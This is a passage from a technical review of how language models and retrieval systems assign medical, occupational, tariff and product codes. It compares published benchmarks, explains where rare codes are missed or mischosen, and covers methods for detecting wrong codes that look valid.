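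*Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools* (Kwan, 2024) reported no failures at either stage. The search returned 15 candidates, and GPT-3.5 picked the right code for all 100 test conditions, compared with 6 from memory. But the test conditions read like official descriptions, such as "Open bite of unspecified thumb with damage to nail, sequela", which a doctor is unlikely to write in a note. Kwan also built the search index from the official list, so the task was close to finding a description in a list of descriptions. A journal version, *Enhancing the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Medical Coding* (Kwan, Chen and Cheung), reports the same scores and acknowledges that the study covered only single-term conditions.

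Many of the test codes must be very rare in hospital records, yet the search found them all. A rare code is therefore no harder to retrieve than a common one if the text uses the official wording.

Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested retrieval on 36,062 job descriptions from a study of lymphoma in Eastern Asia. The code list was ISCO-88, the predecessor of ISCO-08, with 390 groups at its finest level. The search returned 30 candidate codes for each job description. A small language model, Qwen3-14B, cut these to five and then chose one. The program repeated this five times and took a majority vote.

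| Outcome | Share of job descriptions |
|---|---|
| Right group not among the 30 candidates | 12.2% |
| Among the 30, but not in the shortlist of five | 18.4% |
| In the shortlist, but not the final answer | 26.8% |
| Right | 42.6% |

The split between the two middle rows is approximate because of the vote, but most errors clearly came from choosing. Three older tools scored between 17.7% and 26.0% on the same data. The human coding centres agreed on only 51–56% of jobs, so some of the system's answers that were counted as errors are probably defensible.

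Often the text does not contain enough information to choose a code. Bookkeepers and bookkeeping clerks do similar work at different skill levels, and people rarely mention skill level when describing their job. The system got 2.3% of the bookkeepers right and classified more than half of them as clerks. It did equally badly on directors and chief executives, whom ISCO-88 separates from general managers by the size of the company. Langezaal and colleagues suspect that the human coders looked up the employers, which the system could not do.

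The codes are used to estimate what people were exposed to at work, and many wrong codes lead to the same estimate as the right code. For the 12 kinds of exposure in one standard table, the estimate was right for between 89.9% and 98.6% of all jobs. But among jobs that involved exposure to aromatic solvents, it was right for only 72.7%.

### Why the right code is missing from the results

Missing codes are a much bigger problem on medical lists, where the retrieved candidates cover a much smaller share of the list. Thirty candidates are about 6% of Langezaal and colleagues' index, while 50 are less than 0.1% of ICD-10-CM. In *Developing an ICD-10 Coding Assistant*, Puts (2025) searched for the codes of diagnoses in Spanish clinical cases. The right code was missing from the top 50 results for 160 of 380 diagnoses (42.1%). This fell to 37.1% when GPT-4 first rewrote each phrase in the style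 of an official description.

One reason is that official descriptions can be very broad. Puts gives the example of "lower limb weakness", which coders must file under "Other malaise". The two phrases share no words and are only loosely related in meaning. Leftover entries are especially hard to find because their descriptions consist mainly of what they exclude. In the occupational data, "Administrative associate professionals not elsewhere classified" accounted for 4.9% of all jobs, but the search often failed to return it, and the system coded only 1.5% of those jobs correctly. Index entries also name similar occupations that belong elsewhere, and Langezaal and colleagues suspect that the search cannot distinguish these exclusions from the occupations an entry covers.

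Rare conditions may also be at a disadvantage because the program that computes the vectors learns from its training text which phrases mean the same thing. That text probably includes "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" together many times, but it may contain few alternative names for a rare disease.

*MedCodER* (Das Baksi, Soba and colleagues, 2025) depends less on search because it also uses the model's memory. GPT-4o lists each diagnosis in the note with its supporting sentences and a code from memory. A search over official descriptions and medical synonyms adds more candidates, and GPT-4o then ranks them all. On 184 synthetic outpatient notes, MedCodER scored a micro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.40 for both PLM-ICD and a simple prompt. Ranking the combined candidates worked better than using either source alone.

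In two of the worked examples, memory and search corrected each other. For a bruised right knee, memory gave the right code, S80.01XA, while the search ranked first the truncated S80.01, a heading that coders are not allowed to report. Retrieval therefore guarantees a valid code only if the index leaves out such headings. For a left shoulder problem, memory gave the code for an unspecified side and the search gave the right one. For a note about "post-traumatic stenosing tenosynovitis" of a finger, which is listed officially as trigger finger, memory, search and the final ranking each produced a knee code.

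Das Baksi and colleagues report only micro averages, so their results do not show how MedCodER performs on rare codes. MedCodER's first step found only 85% of the diagnoses, and the later steps could not recover the rest.

*Code Like Humans* gives the best breakdown of failed searches. Its program, CodeSeeker, searches the alphabetical index, which includes synonyms and older names for diseases, instead of the official descriptions. The first step marks passages that may need a code, the second matches each passage to terms in the index, the third checks the resulting codes against the guidelines for the relevant chapter, and the fourth resolves conflicts between them. With the largest model and a reduced list of about 1,000 codes, recall fell from 62% after the first step to 47% after the last, while precision rose from 6% to 40%. The first step therefore missed 38 of every 100 correct codes,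 and the later steps discarded another 15.

The researchers then tested the search on its own. The right entry was among the top 25 results for 81% of codes when the search used passages marked by human experts, and for 60% when it used passages marked by the model. Poor matching and overlooked passages therefore each lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points. The model often overlooked phrases such as "quit smoking" and "Hx of CVA" (history of stroke). The search did badly on injuries, external causes and tumours even with the experts' passages.

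Results also look better on a reduced list than on a full one. When a 70-billion-parameter version of the system had to search all 70,000 codes instead of about 1,000, its micro F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32 and its macro F1 from 0.24 to 0.14.

### Choosing between close neighbours

Returning more candidates makes the right code more likely to be among them, but also gives the model more plausible wrong codes to choose from. Yuan and colleagues measured both effects. Their method starts with a code from any source and adds its neighbours in the hierarchy and the index, usually a few dozen from each. The model then reads the note again and picks the best match.

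Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from lists of code descriptions that always included the right one. It was correct 88.3% of the time when the list covered codes under the same heading, and 82.2% of the time when it covered all the neighbours combined. Printing the codes next to the descriptions lowered the second figure to 77.3%, so the codes seem to have been a distraction.

The gains were smaller in the complete system, where the starting code could be wrong:

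| Source of the first code | F1 before | F1 after the model's choice | F1 with a perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a detailed prompt | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |

The second look corrects some errors, such as a code for pain in the right knee when the note describes the left. It can also replace a correct code with a wrong one, which matters more when most of the codes are already correct. This probably explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nothing. The last column shows that even a perfect choice cannot recover a code far from the starting point. In one case, the starting code was R78.71 and the correct one was R79.9, in the next category. The model changed its answer to R78.9, which is closer in meaning but still wrong.

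These scores come from 120 test notes, and Yuan and colleagues did not separate rare codes from common ones. Their method suits errors in the later characters of a code, which are common when a model recalls codes from memory. It does little when a system replaces a rare disease with a common one from another chapter.

A classifier can also supply the candidates. In *Integrating Agentic AI to Automate ICD-10 Medical Coding*, Akkhawatthanakun, Narupiyakul and colleagues (2025) used PLM-ICD to propose 15 codes for each of 19,801 MIMIC-IV summaries, then prompted language models to remove the unsupported ones. With Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), precision fell slightly, from 55.8% before filtering to 55.1% after. The paper presents the model's removal of 73% of the false positives as a success, but for precision to stay level, the model must have removed roughly the same share of the correct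 codes, so deleting codes at random would have worked about as well. The paper does not report recall, and filtering could not recover a rare code outside the first 15.

### Agents with access to the coding manuals

A fixed sequence of steps cannot return to the index when a later finding requires another code. Yock and colleagues tested whether an agent that chooses its own next step does better. To get enough rare codes, they divided MIMIC-IV summaries into three groups by the rarest code in each summary and drew 50 from each group. They scored codes in the rare and common bands described earlier and in an uncommon band between them (101–1,000 training occurrences).

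The agent could search the index, the code list, the guidelines, and separate tables for drugs, tumours and external causes. A second set of summaries tested injury and external-cause codes. Assigning these often takes several steps because the guidelines require separate codes for the injury, its cause and the place where it happened.

| System (micro F1) | Rare | Uncommon | Common | Injury set: rare | Injury set: uncommon | Injury set: common |
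|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
| CodeSeeker, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |

CodeSeeker has the best result on rare codes, 0.560 (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.61), but its score depends heavily on the model. With GPT-5.2, CodeSeeker scored 0.341, about the same as the GPT-5.2 agent at 0.329. The agents built on four other models scored between 0.209 and 0.304.

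CodeSeeker found almost none of the codes in the injury set. Yock and colleagues attribute this to its fixed search, which cannot retrieve the cause and place codes that must accompany an injury code. That fits the poor search results for the same chapters in *Code Like Humans*. But the set also includes codes for the injuries themselves, which the notes do describe, so the missing cause and place codes cannot fully explain a score near zero. The seventh character, which most injury codes need and the index does not supply, may also be a reason, but the study did not test this.

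PLM-ICD did best on the common injury codes even though it doesn't look codes up. Coders add a code for where the injury happened because the guidelines require it, and the note may not prompt them to. A classifier like PLM-ICD can learn this pattern from past records, but an agent only finds the code if it searches for it.

The agents often did not search for these codes. Of the injury codes they missed, 66% never appeared in their search results. The figure was 86% for codes for the cause and 83% for codes for the place. Once an agent had found the base code, it rarely chose the wrong seventh character.

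False positives had a different cause. The agent had opened and read the full entries for between 74% and 95% of the wrong codes it submitted. Reading an entry confirms that the code exists and shows what it means, but the agent still has to judge whether the patient's record supports the code.

That judgement can be a fine one, as with a patient who had abdominal pain and a discharge diagnosis of colitis "vs." acute appendicitis. The agent looked up both conditions and the guideline on uncertain diagnoses, which requires coding both as confirmed for a hospital inpatient. It also submitted a code for sleep apnoea, which the note listed under past history. The human coders had left that code out, so it counted as an error, although Yock and colleagues consider the agent's reasoning defensible.

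In all six models, correct codes tended to appear earlier in the agent's session than incorrect ones. The effect is weak, as the effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen correct code appeared before a randomly chosen wrong one about 60–65% of the time. Yock and colleagues call this order a reliable signal for improving precision, but they did not report it by frequency band. If agents look up the main diagnosis first and main diagnoses tend to have common codes, discarding codes found late could remove many of the rare ones.

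To measure what the tools contributed, Yock and colleagues ran three of the models with and without them. On rare codes, F1 roughly doubled for each model. For Claude Opus 4.6, most of the improvement was in precision:

| Band | Recall without tools | Recall with tools | Precision without tools | Precision with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 32.2% | 39.9% | 12.7% | 31.7% |
| Uncommon | 34.1% | 39.1% | 24.5% | 46.7% |
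| Common | 46.0% | 50.5% | 54.3% | 67.4% |

The tools prevented many wrong rare codes, but the agent still missed six in ten rare codes. Its gain in recall on these codes is also uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. The other two models started with lower recall and gained more.

All these figures come from small samples from one hospital. The rare band contains 233 reference codes, and the injury set has 480 codes across all three bands. CodeSeeker's deficit on the injury set is large enough to trust, but many of the differences between neighbouring agents are not. The experiment removed all the tools at once, so it does not show which mattered. Some reference codes describe conditions that the summary never mentions, so no lookup could find them.

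### What remains of the rarity effect

Looking codes up greatly weakens the link between a code's frequency and a system's success. In Yock and colleagues' main test, the gap in F1 between common and rare codes was about half as wide for the Claude Opus 4.6 agent as for PLM-ICD, and it almost disappeared for CodeSeeker with the same model. In occupational coding, the macro F1 of 0.39 was close to the overall accuracy of 42.6%, which would be unusual for a trained classifier. The system did very badly on some of the most common groups but coded 95.1% of primary school teachers correctly. Success seems to depend more on how clearly the text matches an entry than on how often that entry is used.

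Models still miss many rare codes. Langezaal and colleagues found 55 rare groups with an F1 of zero, out of nearly 400 in the data. In Yock and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6's searches found 59% of the rare codes, and it submitted about 40%. It therefore missed about 41% in searching and found but did not submit another 19%. Searching was a larger obstacle than choosing among the results, the reverse of occupational coding. This difference makes sense because the medical list is more than a hundred times as long and a discharge summary gives far more detail than a job description.

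The largest remaining gap between rare and common codes is in precision. With tools, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was about 11 points lower on rare codes than on common ones, and its precision was 36 points lower. It submitted about two wrong rare codes for every right one. Part of the reason may be that a search ranks codes by how well they fit the text and ignores how often each one applies. In the earlier example of two sibling codes, a phrase favoured the rare code 20 to 1, but the common code was right for 200 of the 240 notes. A system that chose by fit alone would assign the rare code to all 240.

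Langezaal and colleagues see independence from past code frequencies as a strength, because the frequencies of one population can mislead in another. Within a single hospital, though, they are useful evidence. Adding them back does not always help. When Yock and colleagues gave their agents the suggestions of the classifier PLM-ICD as a tool, GPT-5.2 improved on rare codes but Claude Opus 4.6 got worse. Claude ran 31% fewer searches of the index and checked the classifier's suggestions instead.

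## Tariff and product codes: errors down a hierarchy

In customs classification, several tariff entries often match the same product, and legal rules determine which one applies. A system that has retrieved the correct entry must still reject others that fit the text equally well.

### How a ten-digit code is built

The international part of a tariff code has three levels of two digits each. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, count 96 chapters, 1,228 headings and 5,612 subheadings. The United States adds four more digits. The first two normally determine the rate of duty, and the last two are used for trade statistics.

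The test products in *HSCODECOMP* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) include an online listing for "Pink Nitrile Gloves Disposable Latex". The title suggests chapter 40, which covers rubbers such as nitrile and latex. But the seller entered PVC in the material field, and PVC is a plastic, which belongs in chapter 39.

| Digits | Plastic gloves, 3926.20.1020 | Rubber gloves, 4015.19.1110 |
|---|---|---|
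| 1–2, chapter | plastics | rubber |
| 3–4, heading | other articles of plastics | clothing and accessories of vulcanised rubber |
| 5–6, subheading | clothing and accessories, including gloves | other gloves |
| 7–8, US duty line | seamless | seamless |
| 9–10, US statistics | disposable | disposable |

Human experts, who did not test the gloves, chose the plastic code because they trusted the material field over the title. An AI agent noted that PVC gloves would belong in chapter 39, but it followed the title and returned 4015.19.1010, an obsolete rubber code. With the current final digits, the code would have been valid and wrong only about the material.

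### How the rules choose a heading

Classifiers apply six General Interpretive Rules in order. Rule 1 relies on the wording of the headings and the legal notes attached to them. Rule 2 extends a heading to unfinished goods and mixtures. If several headings still fit, Rule 3 gives priority to the most specific one, then to the one for the component that gives the product its essential character, then to the last in numerical order. If none fits, Rule 4 uses the heading for the most similar goods. Rule 5 covers packaging, and Rule 6 repeats the procedure for subheadings, one level at a time.

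*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) works through a listing for "HD hydrogel film for all phones", a self-adhesive plastic screen protector. The film is not a phone part, because a phone is complete without it. This rules out heading 8517 (phones and their parts), although the everyday description suggests it. Three headings for plastics remain: 3919 (self-adhesive sheets and film), 3920 (other sheets and film) and 3926 (other articles). Heading 3919 is the most specific, and the six-digit code is 3919.90.

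### Two benchmarks

Most of the evidence on US codes comes from two test sets. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) collects rulings in which US customs told importers how to classify particular products. HSCodeComp, the source of the gloves and the film, uses listings from a large shopping platform. Its peer-reviewed version is *HSCODECOMP* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| | ATLAS | HSCodeComp |
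|---|---|---|
| Source | US customs rulings | shopping listings that experts coded |
| Size | 18,731 rulings, 2,992 codes; 200 test items | 632 products, 352 codes |
| Best original result, six digits | 57.5% | 62.4% |
| Best original result, ten digits | 40.0% | 46.8% |
| Human experts, ten digits | not measured | 95.0% |
| Results by code frequency | none | none |

The best ATLAS result came from Llama 3.3 70B after fine-tuning on the rulings. Without this training, GPT-5 scored 55.5% at six digits and 25.0% at ten. With 200 test items, the two-point gap at six digits could easily be chance, but the gap at ten digits is too large to be explained that way. The test may also be easier than real work, because a language model wrote the product descriptions after seeing each ruling and its code and may have included the facts that decide the classification.

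On HSCodeComp, the best system was an agent that used GPT-5, search tools and product images. The 95% human figure measures agreement with other experts, because experts also assigned the reference codes.

Neither benchmark shows how accuracy varies with a code's frequency. In HSCodeComp, 256 of the 352 codes occur only once, but this is a poor guide to how rare they are in trade, because the researchers removed listings that shared both a category and a code. Lan and colleagues do report results by product category, and conclude that the hardest products are concentrated in rare categories. The evidence is weak, because the categories are so small. Every system got the same six of the eight "Novelty & Special Use" products wrong, but two even smaller categories, with five and two products, had no product that every system got wrong.

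Lan and colleagues found that removing the best agent's access to past customs rulings lowered its ten-digit accuracy by only 0.3 points, while removing the tariff rules lowered it by 10.1 points. The rulings may have helped so little because the experts who coded the products rarely found one on a similar product. Adding an expert-written guide to the interpretive rules lowered the best agent's accuracy from 46.8% to 43.8%, though another agent improved slightly.

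The researchers also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 175,000 rulings to predict the full code directly. It classified one of 632 products correctly (0.16%). The large number of rare codes, which the researchers blame, cannot fully explain this score. Thirteen codes account for 171 of the products, so always answering with the most frequent code would score at least 2%.

Zhang and colleagues' later system follows a fixed sequence of search and ranking steps. It reached 64.2% accuracy at six digits on HSCodeComp, classifying only 12 more products correctly than the earlier agent. It uses the Chinese tariff, so it has no score for the US-specific digits. In 35 of its 158 heading-level errors, the search missed the right heading. In another 102, the system kept the right heading among its final candidates but ranked a different one first.

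The highest score on ATLAS is claimed by a vendor, Harmonize.ai, which says in *How We Measured 96.5% 10-digit HTS Accuracy* that its product matched 193 of the 200 test codes. The product searches an index of 73,962 customs rulings. The ATLAS test items come from the same public database, and the company does not mention removing them from its index, so the product may have looked up the answers. The company credits o3-mini on that page but GPT-4o in *How We Achieved 96.5% HTS Classification Accuracy with AI*. Zhang and colleagues know of only one published comparison of commercial tools on US data, Judy's *Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models* (2024), which used 100 rulings.

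### How errors compound

Assigning a full US tariff code requires five successive choices, and errors compound across them, as they do across tokens when a model writes a code from memory. If a model makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones were right, it gets 59% of full codes right.

Lan and colleagues report enough to calculate the real figures. Each row below counts only products whose earlier digits were all correct. Both systems use GPT-5 and product images.

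| Choice | GPT-5 from memory | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Heading | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Subheading | 84.6% | 86.6% |
| Digits 7–8 | 69.1% | 84.0% |
| Digits 9–10 | 70.6% | 89.4% |
| Full code | 29.3% | 46.8% |

The agent chooses correctly at least 82% of the time at each level when the earlier levels are correct, but it gets fewer than half of the full codes right. Its tools helped mainly with the US digits and did not help with the chapter. If it always chose the right chapter and its accuracy at later levels stayed the same, it would still get only 57% of the codes right.

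Fine-tuning had a similar effect on ATLAS. The fine-tuned model got 115 codes right at six digits and GPT-5 got 111, but the fine-tuned model got 80 full codes right, compared with 50 for GPT-5. Both remedies supply details that a model is unlikely to have memorised, but they don't help much with the early choices, which depend on judging what the product is.

A wrong choice early in the hierarchy is hard to notice later because the wrong branch usually contains a code that fits. For example, one HSCodeComp product is a safety cage in which a forklift lifts workers. The correct code, 8431.20.0000, is for forklift parts, but three commercial research agents each returned a complete ten-digit code under a different wrong heading: articles of steel, other lifting machinery, and forklift trucks themselves.

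### Classes called "other"

Code 3926.90.9989 is described as "other articles of plastics" and then as "other" at each of the next three levels. Each of these residual classes covers whatever its siblings leave out, so a classifier needs the siblings' descriptions to determine what belongs there.

Text similarity can favor a residual code too much or too little. "Other articles of plastics" loosely matches anything made of plastic, including the phone film that heading 3919 covers. A bare "other" matches nothing, so a search may never return it, as happened with the leftover occupation codes. Choosing a residual code correctly means rejecting every named sibling. A system that correctly rejects each of ten siblings 98% of the time, with independent errors, will reach the residual code only 82% of the time.

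The meaning of a general entry can also change while its wording stays the same. The 2022 edition of the Harmonized System introduced heading 8524 for flat-panel display modules. Zhang and colleagues argue that a replacement phone screen now belongs there instead of under phone parts. A model trained on older records would have learned to classify the screen as a phone part.

Experts seem to make errors with residual classes too. HSCodeComp's reference code for the phone film is 3926.90, which Zhang and colleagues consider wrong. They examined all 226 products on which their system disagreed with the benchmark at six digits. A language model judged each case, and a human expert then confirmed or changed its verdict. Zhang and colleagues found the system's code better supported in 96 cases and the reference code better supported in 34. Another 83 cases were arguable, and 13 had faulty data.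 They published 13 examples that favour the system, and in five of these the reference code was a residual class and the system had chosen a more specific one.

If these verdicts are right, about 15% of the benchmark's reference codes are doubtful. That is hard to reconcile with Lan and colleagues' check, in which another expert recoded a tenth of the products and disagreed on only 2% of them. In two of the audit's five published examples where the system was supposedly wrong, the stated reason supports the system's code. Zhang and colleagues also give a corrected accuracy of 85.8%, but adding the 96 and 13 cases to the 406 original matches gives 515 of 632, or 81.5%. They did not check the original matches, and in some of these the system and the benchmark may both be wrong.

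The reference code for an imitation-leather camera case is also doubtful. Yang and colleagues criticise an agent for committing to heading 4202 in its first search, and give 3926.90.9989 as the correct code. But heading 4202 lists camera cases by name, so the agent may have been right.

Residual classes also take a lot of work to check, because a reviewer has to rule out the same sibling codes as the original classifier. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a report from the think tank IAPS, argues that verifying any commodity code takes as much effort as assigning it, so human review saves no labour. That is probably too strong for products that a heading names outright, but it is fair for products classified under "other".

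### Small models trained on local records

A model that writes a code level by level can learn the early digits of a rare code from more common codes that share them. A flat classifier, which treats each complete code as a separate class, cannot do this directly. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on 23,355 cargo descriptions from the Port of Busan. Across 11 small models, average six-digit accuracy was 27.7% with flat classification and 62.7% when the models wrote one digit at a time with invalid digits blocked. Their best complete system reached 71.6%.

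These scores measure agreement with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which assigned the reference codes, so the small models may have learned its mistakes. Of the 2,012 subheadings in the data, 1,576 had fewer than ten records, but the study does not report accuracy for them separately.

Nath, Wadhwa and Perez (2025), in *Domain-Adaptive Small Language Models for Structured Tax Code Prediction*, had better reference codes, because tax and procurement experts had coded their 16,000 test records. They trained small models on about 100,000 product and service descriptions at Dell to assign Indian tax codes, whose goods codes extend the Harmonized System to eight digits. T5, with 60.5 million parameters, reached a macro F1 of 65%, compared with 56% for the flat classifier BERT.

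Nath and colleagues report a macro F1 of 65%, compared with around 10% on full medical lists, but they merged all codes with fewer than 100 training records into a single class, leaving a few hundred classes. The score therefore provides almost no information about accuracy on rare codes. Someone still has to find the actual code for each item in the merged class.

### Duty, and who writes the description

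Suppose the duty on goods worth $100,000 is 3% under one code and 6% under a neighbouring code, or $3,000 and $6,000. If an additional 25% tariff on goods from the country of origin applies only to the second code, the duty under that code rises to $31,000. Errors in the last two digits usually leave the duty unchanged, so the best HSCodeComp agent's accuracy at eight digits (52.4%) is a better guide to how often it gets the duty right than its accuracy at ten (46.8%).

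Zhang and colleagues list later duty adjustments, held shipments and civil penalties among the consequences of a wrong code. Importers have little reason to report a wrong code unless it makes them overpay.

More small sellers now need tariff codes. According to Thomson Reuters' *From hours to minutes*, in June 2026 US customs indefinitely suspended the duty exemption for shipments worth up to $800, so every shipment needs a ten-digit code.

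The importer or seller usually also writes the description. Some descriptions omit the fact that determines the code, as when a Busan cargo record listed frozen "neckbones" without naming the animal, and Gemini assumed pork when it assigned the reference code. Others contain misleading information. The shopping platform had filed the forklift cage under garden furniture. An agent also classified PVC stickers as printed matter, which Yang and colleagues attribute to marketing words such as "aesthetic" and "scrapbooking".

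These cases appear accidental, but a seller could exploit the same weakness. Leaving "self-adhesive" out of the phone film's description removes the fact that puts it in heading 3919. Someone with access to the classification system could also try different wordings until it returned a code with a lower duty. None of these studies tested deliberate manipulation. A customs officer can inspect the goods, and images give a model some evidence independent of the description, but they are not a reliable defence. In Lan and colleagues' test, adding images corrected 6.4% of GPT-5's answers and made 6.2% wrong that had been right.

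### Product categories and stock numbers

Businesses also sort products into public lists not used in customs. UNSPSC, a United Nations list for purchasing, has four levels of two digits each. GPC, from the barcode organisation GS1, groups retail products into small categories called bricks. Both resemble tariff codes in structure. Nath and colleagues suggest extending their method to UNSPSC but did not test this. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models handled abbreviated and incomplete product descriptions better than trained classifiers.

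A stock number is more specific than any of these codes because it identifies one article in one size and pack. None of the tariff or tax studies tested stock numbers, so we can only infer the likely errors from how each method works.

If a shop replaces a 500 ml bottle with a 450 ml one, a classifier trained on past orders has no examples of the new bottle and will keep assigning the old product code. Looking up the code in the product list catches this error only if the shop has deleted the old entry, and many shops keep old entries to process returns. A search of the product index can find the new bottle as soon as someone adds its description.

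Near-duplicates are harder for a search to tell apart. A glove in five sizes, four colours and three pack sizes has 60 stock numbers with almost identical descriptions, so their vectors will be nearly identical too, even though the size may be all that matters to the customer. It is safer to extract the size, colour and pack size as separate fields and require an exact match on each. If an order omits the size, the only reliable solution is to ask the customer, because a classifier will tend to pick the best-selling size and get orders for rare sizes wrong.

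A firm's private stock numbers are unlikely to appear in a language model's training text, so models should recall them no better than the identifiers of unannotated HPO terms, which they almost always got wrong. A lookup catches fewer invented numbers when a larger share of the possible numbers is in use, as with article numbers in statutes. If 10,000 of the 100,000 possible five-digit numbers are in use, a random guess will match a real product one time in ten. Retail barcode numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, which catches any single mistyped digit. A random number passes that check one time in ten, and the correct barcode of the wrong product always passes.

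## Detecting a wrong code that looks right

A valid code for the wrong item passes every lookup and check-digit test, so detecting it without having a person check every code requires some other sign that the answer is doubtful. Researchers have tested many such signs, and most work moderately well on average. Very few have measured them on rare codes, where there are good reasons to expect worse results.

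### Measuring an error detector

An error detector gives every answer a suspicion score. The usual measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used earlier for predicting recall failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) uses it because it can compare detectors whose scores have different scales. But *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* points out that AUROC does not describe performance at any particular threshold.

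An average over all items also hides the results for rare codes. In the invented workload of 10,000 items, the system made 490 errors on items with common codes and 100 on items with rare codes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the common-code errors and 30% of the rare-code errors, and reviewers correct every error it catches.

| True code | Errors | Caught | Missed | Items still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
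| Common | 490 | 392 | 98 | 1.0% |
| Rare | 100 | 30 | 70 | 35.0% |
| All | 590 | 422 | 168 | 1.7% |

The detector catches 72% of all errors and raises accuracy from 94.1% to 98.3%. But 70 of the 200 rare items still have the wrong code, and these 70 make up 42% of the remaining errors.

A pooled AUROC would barely reflect this. It compares each of the 590 wrong answers with each of the 9,410 right ones, which makes about 5.6 million pairs. Only 10,000 of those pairs, or 0.2%, consist of two rare items. Pooling can also make a useless detector appear better than chance. A detector that recognised only whether an item was rare would have a pooled AUROC of 0.58, because rare items are miscoded more often, but it would score 0.5 within each band.

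AUROC therefore needs to be reported by frequency band. Grouping by the reference code shows whether the detector finds rare items that the system missed, while grouping by the assigned code shows whether it separates the system's correct rare codes from its wrong ones. Either way, each band has to pool many codes, because even with 100 wrong and 100 right answers, an AUROC of 0.70 is uncertain by about 0.07 in each direction.

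None of the studies of these signals reports AUROC by code frequency, so most of what follows about rare codes is extrapolation.

| Signal | What it needs | Tested on a code list? | Tested on rare codes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, classifier scores | access to the probabilities | yes | no |
| Stated confidence | a few extra tokens | yes | no |
| Agreement across repeated samples | several runs per item | no | no |
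| Agreement between models | one run per model | yes, for the accuracy of a vote | no |
| Comparing the code's description with the text | a lookup and a comparison | only as part of a verifier | no |
| Separate verifier | another model call, often one per code | yes | not separately |
| Internal-state probes | access to the model's internals, labelled errors | no | no |
| Outside facts | counts or other records | yes | yes |

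### Token probabilities and classifier scores

Multiplying the probabilities of a code's tokens gives a probability for the whole code. This takes almost no extra work if the provider reveals the token probabilities. It is a weak signal of errors in biographical facts. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested it on names and other entities that models had got wrong. Across a range of open models, AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.62 for token likelihood and between 0.54 and 0.66 for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A more elaborate score called Focus reached about 0.78.

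Systems that block invalid codes should record the probabilities before masking, because the mask raises them without any new evidence about the patient.

In the example of two sibling codes, the same phrase appeared in 240 notes, of which 200 belonged under the common code and 40 under the rare one. If the notes contain no other clue, an accurate model gives the common code a probability of 83% every time. That probability is perfectly calibrated, but it is the same for the 200 right answers and the 40 wrong ones, so AUROC among these notes is 0.5 and no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones.

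Classifiers also produce a score for every code. *Dynamically Acquiring Text Content to Enable the Classification of Lesser-known Entities* (2026) raised precision on industry codes above 90% by accepting only high-scoring answers, but this lowered recall. The entities were obscure, but their codes were not necessarily rare.

*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 uncertainty scores on the 50 most frequent ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV. The paper measured how much micro F1 improved when a system set aside the notes each score rated most uncertain, on a scale where 0 is no better than random selection and 1 is perfect. A simple score based on the classifier's own probabilities reached 0.25. The best methods reached 0.34 by also using how much a note differed from the training notes. Monte Carlo dropout,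 which runs the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary, did worse than random selection.

Rejecting individual codes instead of whole notes helped more at first, but F1 fell sharply once the rejection rate passed about 10%, because a single threshold discarded too many correct uses of some codes. This happened among the 50 most frequent codes, and it is likely to be worse among codes with three examples.

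### Stated confidence

Researchers can ask the model how sure it is. In *Industry Classification of GitHub Repositories Using the North American Industry Classification System*, Xu and Quispe (2026) had GPT-4.1 rate from 1 to 10 how well software projects fitted an industry sector, and kept those rated 8 or higher. Research assistants then checked 2,421 of them.

| Rating | Projects | Right | Wrong | Share right |
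|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 314 | 285 | 29 | 90.8% |
| 9 | 1,965 | 1,922 | 43 | 97.8% |
| 10 | 142 | 141 | 1 | 99.3% |

Accuracy rises with the rating, but most errors and most right answers are rated 9, and the counts imply an AUROC of only 0.65. Accuracy would probably vary more across ratings if the sample included ratings below 8.

The same rating was also less reliable in some sectors than in others. At a rating of 8, only 4 of 20 manufacturing classifications were correct, compared with 281 of 294 in the other sectors. Rarity does not explain the difference, since the two smallest sectors, mining and construction, had overall precision of 100% and 96%, while manufacturing and wholesale trade each had 73%. Xu and Quispe attribute the errors to general supply-chain software that resembles software for those two sectors. The study covers only 19 sectors, each with at least 82 projects,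 so it cannot show what happens with truly rare codes.

### The Insee recoding experiment

The largest test of stated confidence on a coding task comes from Insee, France's national statistics institute. *Recoding NACE 2.0 to NACE 2.1 with LLMs* (2026) describes how Insee prepared for a revision of NACE, the European Union's list of economic activities. Insee's classifier had been trained on 2.7 million business descriptions with old codes. For 52% of these descriptions, about 1.4 million, the old code corresponded to several new ones, typically two to five, so a conversion table could not determine the new code.

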